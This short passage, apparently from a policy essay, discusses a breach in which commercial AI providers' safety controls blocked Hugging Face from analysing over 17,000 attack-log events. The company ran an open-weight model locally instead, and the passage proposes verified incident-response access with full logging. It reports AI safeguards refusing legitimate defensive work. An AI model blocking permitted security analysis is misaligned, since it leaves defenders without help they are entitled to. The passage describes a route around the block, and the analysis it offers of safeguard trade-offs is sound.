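The breach also exposed a conflict between preventing misuse and responding to an attack. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety controls blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. It wrote that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Ranking the aims doesn't resolve this conflict, because strict controls usually improve security but hampered it here.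 The remit could instead require developers to verify incident response teams in advance, give them access within an hour, and record everything the teams ask the model to do.
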